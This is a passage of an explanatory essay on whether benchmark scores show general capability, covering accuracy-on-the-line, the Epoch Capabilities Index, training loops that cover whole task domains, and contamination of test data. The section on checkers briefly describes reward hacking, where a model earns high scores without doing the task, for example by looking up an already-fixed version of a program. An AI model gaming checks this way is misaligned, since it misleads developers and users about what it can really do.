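In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in many other settings, using more than 3,000 models. For each pair of data sources, they trained a range of models on one, tested them on both, and plotted the two accuracies on the probit scale. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new source that a straight line accounts for.

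| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from cameras in other places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise | 0.44 |
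| Tissue samples from some hospitals | Samples from another hospital | No clear line |

Where models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images fell close to a line, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. In those cases, models that did better on familiar images also did better on unfamiliar ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) links this to a similar line in how often pairs of models give the same answer, which researchers can measure without knowing the right answers.

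But the line doesn't show how a model gets its answers. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training images, lay on the same line as neural networks. These classifiers work much like Chollet's program that copies stored video-game actions. Their scores still ranked them correctly on the new data, so a ranking that carries over is compatible with both of the first two views.

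### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception was the task of finding tumours in images of breast-cancer tissue, which hospitals stain and photograph differently. Models that scored 95% on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Scores on samples from familiar hospitals were therefore little help in choosing a model for the new one.

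When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, scores also fit the line poorly, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. This agrees with their mathematical account, in which the line depends on how the statistical structure of the data changes. The account also predicts that scores can depart from the line if someone who knows the models chooses the shift to expose their weaknesses.

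Another exception matters more for language models. Some classifiers trained on ImageNet before training on the wildlife photographs. They did better on both familiar and unfamiliar cameras, but they followed a different line from classifiers trained only on wildlife (their R² was 0.881, against 0.536 in the table). Models with the same score on familiar data can therefore perform differently on new data, depending on what they learned beforehand. Language-model developers each choose their own training text, so we shouldn't assume that their models lie on one line.

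Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data, combined with features unrelated to the right answer, can be enough to cause this reversal. Resistance to one kind of change also often doesn't help with another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that those that coped well with artificial changes, such as added noise, often had little or no advantage on naturally different photographs.

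### One dimension behind many language-model scores

Researchers have rebuilt some language benchmarks too, including GSM8K as GSM1k, but they rarely know which data resembles what a language model was trained on. Much of the case for a general ability therefore comes from comparing scores across many benchmarks.

Principal component analysis is a standard way to do this. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If a few components account for most of the variation in the table, a few numbers can describe each model fairly well.

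In a simple case, all k benchmarks vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, which is zero or more. The first component then weights all the benchmarks equally, and its share of the total variance is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

This figure is 5% for twenty unrelated benchmarks, 52.5% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 100% if all the benchmarks rank and space the models identically.

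In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied the method to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. Among the twelve benchmarks that made up most of the component, the weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The twelve also included programming tasks and games, so a model that was better than others at science questions tended to be better at those as well.

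Epoch AI also compared the components with those of random data in a table of the same shape. Only the first clearly stood out from the random data. The second was borderline, and the analysis gives no figure for its share of the variance. This second component weights office tasks and operating a computer positively, and video questions and very hard mathematics negatively. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

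Half the variance is a lot for one number, but the analysis may overstate how closely the benchmarks are related. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar entries in the data. Also, the component describes how language models differ from one another, not necessarily how they differ from people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

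### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general dimension into a single scale, even for models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict scores by

score = σ[α(C − D)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

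The function σ is another S-shaped curve, so this is almost the same formula Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet, with C as the model's skill. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is high when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty D to 0 and the slope α to 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of language understanding. On this scale they estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 2, it would predict 11% and 50%. The same difference in capability would therefore produce a gap of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 39 on the harder benchmark.

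They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. The deviations from the predictions partly matched developers' priorities. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

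A stronger test is whether the combined score predicts something outside the benchmarks used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a line to 60% of the models and used it to predict the logarithm of the time horizon for the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. This is good evidence that the combined score is more informative than most single scores. But newer models tend to do better on both measures, and any two things that rise steadily over the same years will correlate, so 0.85 probably overstates how well the combined score would distinguish between models released at the same time.

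The published index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A 2026 version combined 41 benchmarks. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 by GPT-6 Astra.

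That month Epoch AI also adopted a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra had a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% for Claude Opus 5.5. So the order of closely matched models is often uncertain, even if one fully accepts the index.

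Which model leads can also depend on the domain. In an earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The three-point gap in software is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. Specialisation can therefore decide which of two leading models is better at a task, but it matters much less when comparing models released two years apart.

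All these scores may be too high if developers have prepared their models for the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do it more aggressively. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the effect of leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the distances between them did. This moved Zhu's estimate of how fast quality-adjusted AI prices are falling by 0.49 log points a year, from an original estimate of 0.73, or roughly a halving each year. A reliable ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable measure of how much better one model is than another.

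A high rank also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Two explanations for the single dimension

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because developers do this work to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

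AI history has examples of both narrow ability and ability that carries over. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict loosely selected web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Principal component analysis can't show whether benchmark scores rise together because of a general ability or because some developers spend more on every benchmark. Suppose that each score is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one shared across all the benchmarks and one specific to that benchmark. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.5, and with twenty benchmarks the first component explains 52.5% of the variance. The scores would be the same whether the shared part was a general ability or the developer's budget, spread evenly over twenty separate projects.

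Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, although one might expect them to be if a single ability determined performance in both. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries. That spending isn't decisive either, because specialised training might also improve performance in other areas.

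Epoch AI proposes testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not trained on, to see whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. A strong correlation would favour the deep reading, since no developer would have worked on that skill. The contingent reading would gain support if models high on the index did no better than models far below them. However, outsiders don't know what a model trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample.

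A developer could avoid the first problem by giving one copy of a model extra training in a single domain, then comparing it with an unmodified copy in other domains. Broad gains would support the deep reading, and gains confined to the trained domain would support the contingent one.

The answer matters more for forecasts than for rankings. In the contingent world, models can keep improving broadly for as long as developers can pay for the data and computing power, but work on some tasks brings little improvement on others. A high place on the index would then be a poor guide to performance on tasks that no developer has worked on. Epoch AI's question is also separate from whether any one capability is deep in the sense defined earlier, because a model could have twenty unrelated skills that each work well on unfamiliar tasks of their own kind.

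### Whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another

If there is a general ability to handle unfamiliar data, a model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted test should tend to do unexpectedly well on others. Boglioni and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with their sentence-pair experiment, in which they trained each model on at most 128 examples.

Scores on two unfamiliar tests can rise together without any separate ability to generalise, because a model that has learned the task better will tend to do better on every test. This may be why the raw scores seem to support the general-ability view. Among the models trained on one of the two datasets, for example, the largest OPT model had the highest average on most of the OPT family's tests.

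To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues subtracted the score predicted from the familiar test from each actual score, and used only the differences. Suppose a model's 90% on the familiar test predicts 70% on unfamiliar test A and 60% on unfamiliar test B. If it actually gets 75% and 55%, the differences are +5 and −5 percentage points. The correlation between these differences throughout training shows whether the model tends to do better than expected on B when it does better than expected on A.

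Even for the same two tests, this correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, and it did not consistently strengthen with model size. This is a serious problem for using a single shifted test to certify that a model generalises. It is less of a problem for the view that benchmark scores rank models, because the method deliberately removes the part of performance that the familiar score predicts, which is the part that lies on the line in the ImageNet experiments. The method also follows changes within one model's training, while the ranking view is mainly about differences between models.

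After training on the same dataset, OPT 30B had a final score of 96.1% on the familiar test, and OLMo2 32B, an open model of similar size, had 98.0%. OLMo2 was also ahead on PAWS, by 69.6% to 49.7%, where OPT was at chance. On SciTail, which uses science questions, OPT was ahead by 76.8% to 60.7%. A buyer who ranked the two models by their familiar scores would have chosen the better one for PAWS but the worse one for SciTail.

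## The view that wide enough coverage is sufficient

If a developer can train a model on the kind of task a buyer needs, the buyer may not have to rely on rankings. Some researchers and developers think this approach could work for most of what people want from AI. If training covers nearly every task people value, people will rarely give models an unfamiliar one, and it will matter much less whether the models' skills are deep or shallow.

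In the mixture formula, deeper skill raises b, the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, while wider coverage reduces q, the share of tasks that are unfamiliar. If more training cuts q from 30% to 5%, the system with a = 0.95 and b = 0.40 gets 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 92.25% of the job right instead of 78.5%. An employer would hardly notice the difference between this and the 92.5% achieved by the system with deeper skill.

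### Why coverage might be enough

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, raise this view as a fundamental objection to their own project. They study semantic duplicates, which are training examples with the same content as a test item but different wording. The objection is that developers no longer aim only for models that generalise beyond their training data, and can instead try to cover all common tasks in that data. On this view, someone who wants an expense report filed doesn't care how many similar reports the model has seen.

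According to shash42, developers now need only a description of the target tasks, because they can pay for data that fits it and use models to turn existing data into the required kind. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) writes that teams at AI companies build training environments close to benchmarks, which they can do because benchmark answers are almost always easy to check. Karpathy gives this as a reason for losing trust in benchmarks, but developers can do the same for tasks that customers pay for. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry and found fast-growing demand for environments that simulate office work, such as updating customer records or building spreadsheets.

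Many developers hope that wide training will do more than extend coverage. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, concede that skills trained on narrow tasks generalise poorly, but expect reinforcement learning across thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They estimate that this would take training tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of human work, compared with about six years for the 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek's R1. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it has a commercial interest in the prediction. If they are right, wide training raises b as well as reducing q, and coverage can lead to deep capability.

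### The generate, verify and train loop

*ARC-AGI-3* outlines a simple way to cover a domain: a model generates tasks, solves them, has a reliable checker verify the answers, trains on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a developer's account of training an open model, describes a working system of this kind:

1. A model receives a category of task, such as planning a trip. It gathers relevant data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools for looking things up.
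2. The model writes a simple task and two programs, one that solves the task using the tools and one that checks the answer. It revises the programs until the solution passes, then makes the task harder and updates both.
3. The model in training attempts the tasks. The developers keep only those that it solves at least once in a hundred attempts.
4. The checker scores the attempts, and training makes the reasoning and actions in the successful ones more likely.

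In a full loop, the improved model then goes back to the first step and produces more tasks. DeepSeek ended up with 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with a limit on meal costs that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can easily check whether a plan meets every condition. The model can therefore learn from its occasional successes even if it usually fails. On 50 of these tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time with one attempt and 26% with four.

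The loop can make a secret test familiar without any test item leaking. Suppose that a benchmark draws on K equally common kinds of puzzle, and that a model generates n practice puzzles from the same range. The chance that practice misses a particular kind is

(1 − 1/K)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/K).

With 100,000 kinds of puzzle and a million practice puzzles, the chance that the model never practises a given kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The model has then practised almost every kind of puzzle in the test, although nobody has seen the test, so a search for copied items would find nothing. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

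Developers also use such methods to fix failures in ordinary use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes turning cases in which the model failed DeepSeek's employees into new training environments. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model simulated 4,000 environments based on a small pool of recorded sessions from a digital assistant. Training in these environments raised scores on two tests of such assistants, from 65.4 to 69.7 on one and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the other.

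### How far the training carries over

How much developers have to cover depends on how far training in one environment helps in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained copies of a small model, each in one of five environments, and tested every copy in all five. These are the results in percentage points for the version with 7 billion parameters:

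| Trained in | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered by searching) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (a simple grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points elsewhere. Within an environment, skills carried over well. Training only on the easier shopping tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

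The exceptions show what carried over. Practice at searching raised the shopping score by 18.5 points, apparently because both tasks require good search queries. The model trained on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step, came to rely on that list. This shortcut seems to be why its shopping score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. These models are small by 2026 standards, and each had trained in only one environment.

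Training in more environments produces larger gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four kinds of tool-use task rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from zero to nearly 2,000, though the gains slowed after 500. DeepSeek's developers found that training only on their synthetic tasks improved results on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not used in that training, while training only on programming and search did not. The choice of environments therefore matters as well as the amount of training.

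*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more tasks under one set of rules teach a model to work under those rules, while environments with different rules also give it practice at adapting. For *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), researchers trained models to answer questions by searching a fictional world, then tested them in new worlds with different facts. The models did about as well there, even when the new world was ten times larger. They had learned how to search instead of memorising the facts, but the new worlds followed the same rules as the old one.

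Together, these results suggest that developers need to cover a wide range of rules and ways of interacting, but not every individual task.

### The cost of training for a task

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies would not need to train models in specific office skills, such as making slides, if they expected models to learn well on the job. Patel also gives the reply that it may be cheaper to train a skill once than to have a model relearn it for every user.

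Suppose that training a skill costs F, that learning it on the job costs each firm L, and that N firms need it. Training is cheaper if

F < N × L.

Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 for most training tasks, and about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack, an office messaging program. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate that the computing power to train on a task costs another $480 per training run (64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens), or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs.

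Suppose a skill requires one such replica, at $300,000, and 500 tasks, at $2,000 each plus $2,400 each for computing power. Training then costs $2.5 million. If learning the skill on the job would cost each firm $500 in staff time and mistakes, training is cheaper once more than 5,000 firms need the skill. Millions of firms make slides, so training is cheaper for that skill. But if only one firm uses a particular approval procedure, learning it on the job for $500 is cheaper than training on even a single $200 task, which costs $2,600 with computing power.

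Automatic generation can make the tasks themselves very cheap. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, produced computer tasks with example solutions for about $0.60 each. In the example, this would only cut the total to about $1.5 million, because the replica and the computing power would cost the same as before. Erdil and colleagues argue that cheap tasks are a false economy, since they tend to be less varied and models tend to learn less from them. But Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated computing costs at only $10 to $1,000 per task. At the lower end of that range, cheap tasks would make far more skills worth covering.

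A company's spending on specific skills is weak evidence about how deep its models' capabilities are, because even if the models learned quite well on the job, the company would still save money by training common skills in advance.

### Tasks that developers cannot list, check or repeat

Coverage is hardest to achieve when nobody can list the tasks in advance. shash42 argues that the number of describable kinds of task grows combinatorially, and that everyone wants something slightly different. Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion buys a million environments at $1,000 each, and spending can't keep up with combinatorial growth. Developers can add tasks as users report failures, as DeepSeek does, but the first people to try a new kind of task still depend on the model generalising to it.

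The loop also needs a checker that accepts only good work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, as a top concern. For example, a model asked to fix a program may look up a later version that someone has already fixed. Even without cheating, a model can write a badly designed solution that passes every automatic test, and it won't learn good design from a loop that rewards only passing the tests.

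Some tasks are easy to check but hard to repeat. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, points out that a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a program, but that Amazon would block a thousand automated shoppers. Developers can build a replica of a shop, but not easily one of an election or a new business, where the outcome may take years and nobody can replay events to find out which decision mattered.

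Repetition matters because a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A model that attempted a year-long project once would learn almost nothing from whether it passed or failed.

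Conditions can also change after training. shash42 adds that when models gain a new capability, people try them on new problems, so success creates unfamiliar tasks. Much of what a worker needs to know, such as how a particular organisation works, can be learned only on the job. Patel therefore expects the next big advance to come from models that update their weights using experience at work.

Defenders of the current approach reply that a model may not need to update its weights if it can keep months of work in its context, the text available to it during a session. They may be right, but the model would have to learn unfamiliar things efficiently during the session, so this is an argument for deep capability and not for coverage alone. Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether training on checkable tasks will generalise that far.

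Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow progress but probably not prevent it from accelerating.

### Whether interpolation is as good as generalisation

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that the coverage view is a valid objection, but they argue that developers who rely on coverage should say so, because people usually interpret test scores by assuming that the training data is independent of the test. They also question whether even perfect interpolation, or filling in between known examples, is equivalent in practice to generalising beyond them.

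Whether wide coverage is sufficient depends partly on what counts as filling in the gaps between training tasks. Suppose a task has ten features, such as the software, the language and the type of customer, each with ten possible values. There are then ten billion possible tasks. A million random training tasks would include each value about 100,000 times and each pair of values about 10,000 times. But they would include at most 0.01% of the full combinations, so almost every new task would be a new combination of familiar parts.

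A model that can handle such combinations needs dense coverage only of the parts, not of the whole space. A model that only copies the nearest example will fail whenever the combination changes the correct response. shash42 thinks that models often succeed on new combinations of things they have seen, for example in programming. If that holds widely, interpolation over a large corpus could be as useful as generalisation for most everyday work. It would still not help with a task that has an unfamiliar part, and users may get no warning when they reach such a task.

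## Whether the model has already met the test

Training that covers most useful tasks will probably also cover many of the tests people have written for them. A model may then get a test item right because its training data included that item or one very like it.

### How developers filter out test items

Contamination is exact when the training data contains a test item word for word. This can easily happen by accident because people post benchmarks and discuss the answers on the same websites where developers collect training text.

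Most developers filter out exact copies by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In the simplest version, they list every run of 13 words in the benchmark and delete any training document that contains one. A 40-word question has 28 such runs, so the filter is unlikely to miss an exact copy. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matched stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the run lengths in developers' reports range from 10 words for DeepSeek's R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

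A filter that looks for runs of 13 matching words will miss a test question if every thirteenth word has been changed. Matching shorter runs would catch more rewordings, but it would also delete harmless text that happens to share a common phrase. Word filters also miss semantic duplicates that share hardly any words with the test item. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, includes a task to write a function that reverses only the vowels in a text. Spiesberger and colleagues found a Java program in a model's training data that does the same thing.

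Some duplicates look like different problems. Another MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training data contained a problem that was to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the difference is a sum, so the same procedure solves both.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the published filters on duplicates they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates of competition problems from the website CodeForces and 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP exercises. This was a hard test for the filters because the model's developers had already filtered the data once, which had probably removed the easiest matches.

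More thorough checks are practical for small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is about five million pairs. A model's full training text may contain billions of documents, each of which would have to be compared with every test item.

Outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on the test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests. Outsiders can instead measure whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a test item's text, but Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, reports that such methods do little better than chance on large training corpora when the trained-on and unseen texts are otherwise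 alike. Braun also looked for contamination in models' internal activations and found no reliable sign of it, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI published its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of that data: a random 1% of the text from the main training stage and everything from the later stages that turned the model into an assistant.

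They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b measures this:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. For each test item, the search kept the most similar training texts. A language model then judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the item, and a stronger model checked the ones the first model had accepted.

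Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But false matches could inflate the figures, because each item was compared with many texts. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates would find at least one false match for 63% of items after checking 100 texts for each. Such errors can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the closest texts were judged duplicates. For CodeForces, the judge made very few such errors on a hand-labelled sample, which is reassuring, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

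A bigger problem is that a duplicate can have a different problem statement from the test item and share only its algorithm. This was true of 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates, while only 25.2% were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases. Most people would say that a student who notices that a familiar algorithm solves an unfamiliar-looking problem has shown understanding. The 75.9% is therefore not the share of the test that Olmo 3 had in effect already seen.

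The search also found exact copies of test questions in training data. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. At least 49.5% of its puzzles appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and the share was 70% or more for larger puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

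Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in a training stage with no duplicates of test questions, then to 32.9% in the stage that contained them. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the first increase to better general reasoning and the second to training on the test. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody trained a version without the duplicates for comparison, and reinforcement learning might have raised the score somewhat anyway.

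### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on duplicates of one half only, using worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control, a different benchmark from a related area.

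If the model just stores answers, only the half with duplicates in training (the seen half) should improve. If it gets better at the skill in general, both halves and the control should improve. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for the pattern in between, where both halves improve but the control does not.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuned on | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
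|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Exact duplicates | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | New stories with the same logic | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Exact duplicates | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Exact duplicates | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
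| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

MuSR fits the pattern best. The experiment used its 250 murder mysteries, long stories with two suspects that a program generates from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. Training Olmo 3 on 125 of them raised its accuracy by about 21 points on both those mysteries and the other 125. It can't have memorised the answers to the other 125, which were not in its training data, so it probably learned how the program builds a mystery and how to find the culprit. Training on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR hardly changed the score, so similar subject matter was not enough.

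The flat score on the control is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo 3 began at 28.3% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%. The model could have become considerably better at murder mysteries without its score rising, if these were still too hard for it.

On MBPP, training on exact duplicates raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, much as the memorisation account predicts. Training on semantic duplicates raised both halves by 7 to 9 points and the control by 11.7. This looks like real improvement at writing short programs, at least of the kind found in both benchmarks. Training on varied versions of a task may therefore teach a broader skill than training on the exact test questions.

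The ZebraLogic results also fit poorly with shallow generalisation. Exact duplicates raised accuracy on both halves, paraphrases had almost no effect, and puzzles with shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. Olmo 3 had also met roughly half the puzzles before the experiment began, so it had already seen many of the "unseen" items. The control consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The case for shallow generalisation therefore rests mostly on MuSR.

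A second experiment used a lower rate of duplicates. If 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP item are duplicates of it, those duplicates make up 0.4 × 0.001 of the data, or 4 texts in 10,000. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. They fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then fine-tuned a second copy of each with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the copies trained with duplicates scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen mysteries.

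Four duplicates per item may be realistic, but they made one training example in twenty a murder mystery, which is probably more than a real dataset would devote to one benchmark. Olmo 3 showed no effect after five passes, and more than half of the later difference came from the clean copy getting worse. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing because their clean copies improved but still scored well below the copies trained on duplicates.

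### Fresh tests and GSM1k

When nobody can search the training data, researchers can write new test items and see whether scores drop. The best-known example for language models is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). GSM-Symbolic instead changes the names and numbers in existing problems.

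A drop in score means little if the new problems are harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet test showed, so the team spent most of its effort matching the two sets. Writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without using language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded those where the answers differed. It also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models find large numbers harder.

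Zhang and colleagues then tested the match in three ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets.

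Some later models did up to 8 percentage points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The gap appeared in nearly every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, so chance alone can move a score near 80% by about 2.3 points either way. That is too little to explain an 8-point drop, but it could explain a gap of one or two points. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, had gaps that small or none.

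Even the models with large gaps could solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still got more than half of GSM1k right, which a model that had only memorised GSM8K's answers could not have done. Its GSM8K score was too high, but most of it reflected a skill that also worked on new problems.

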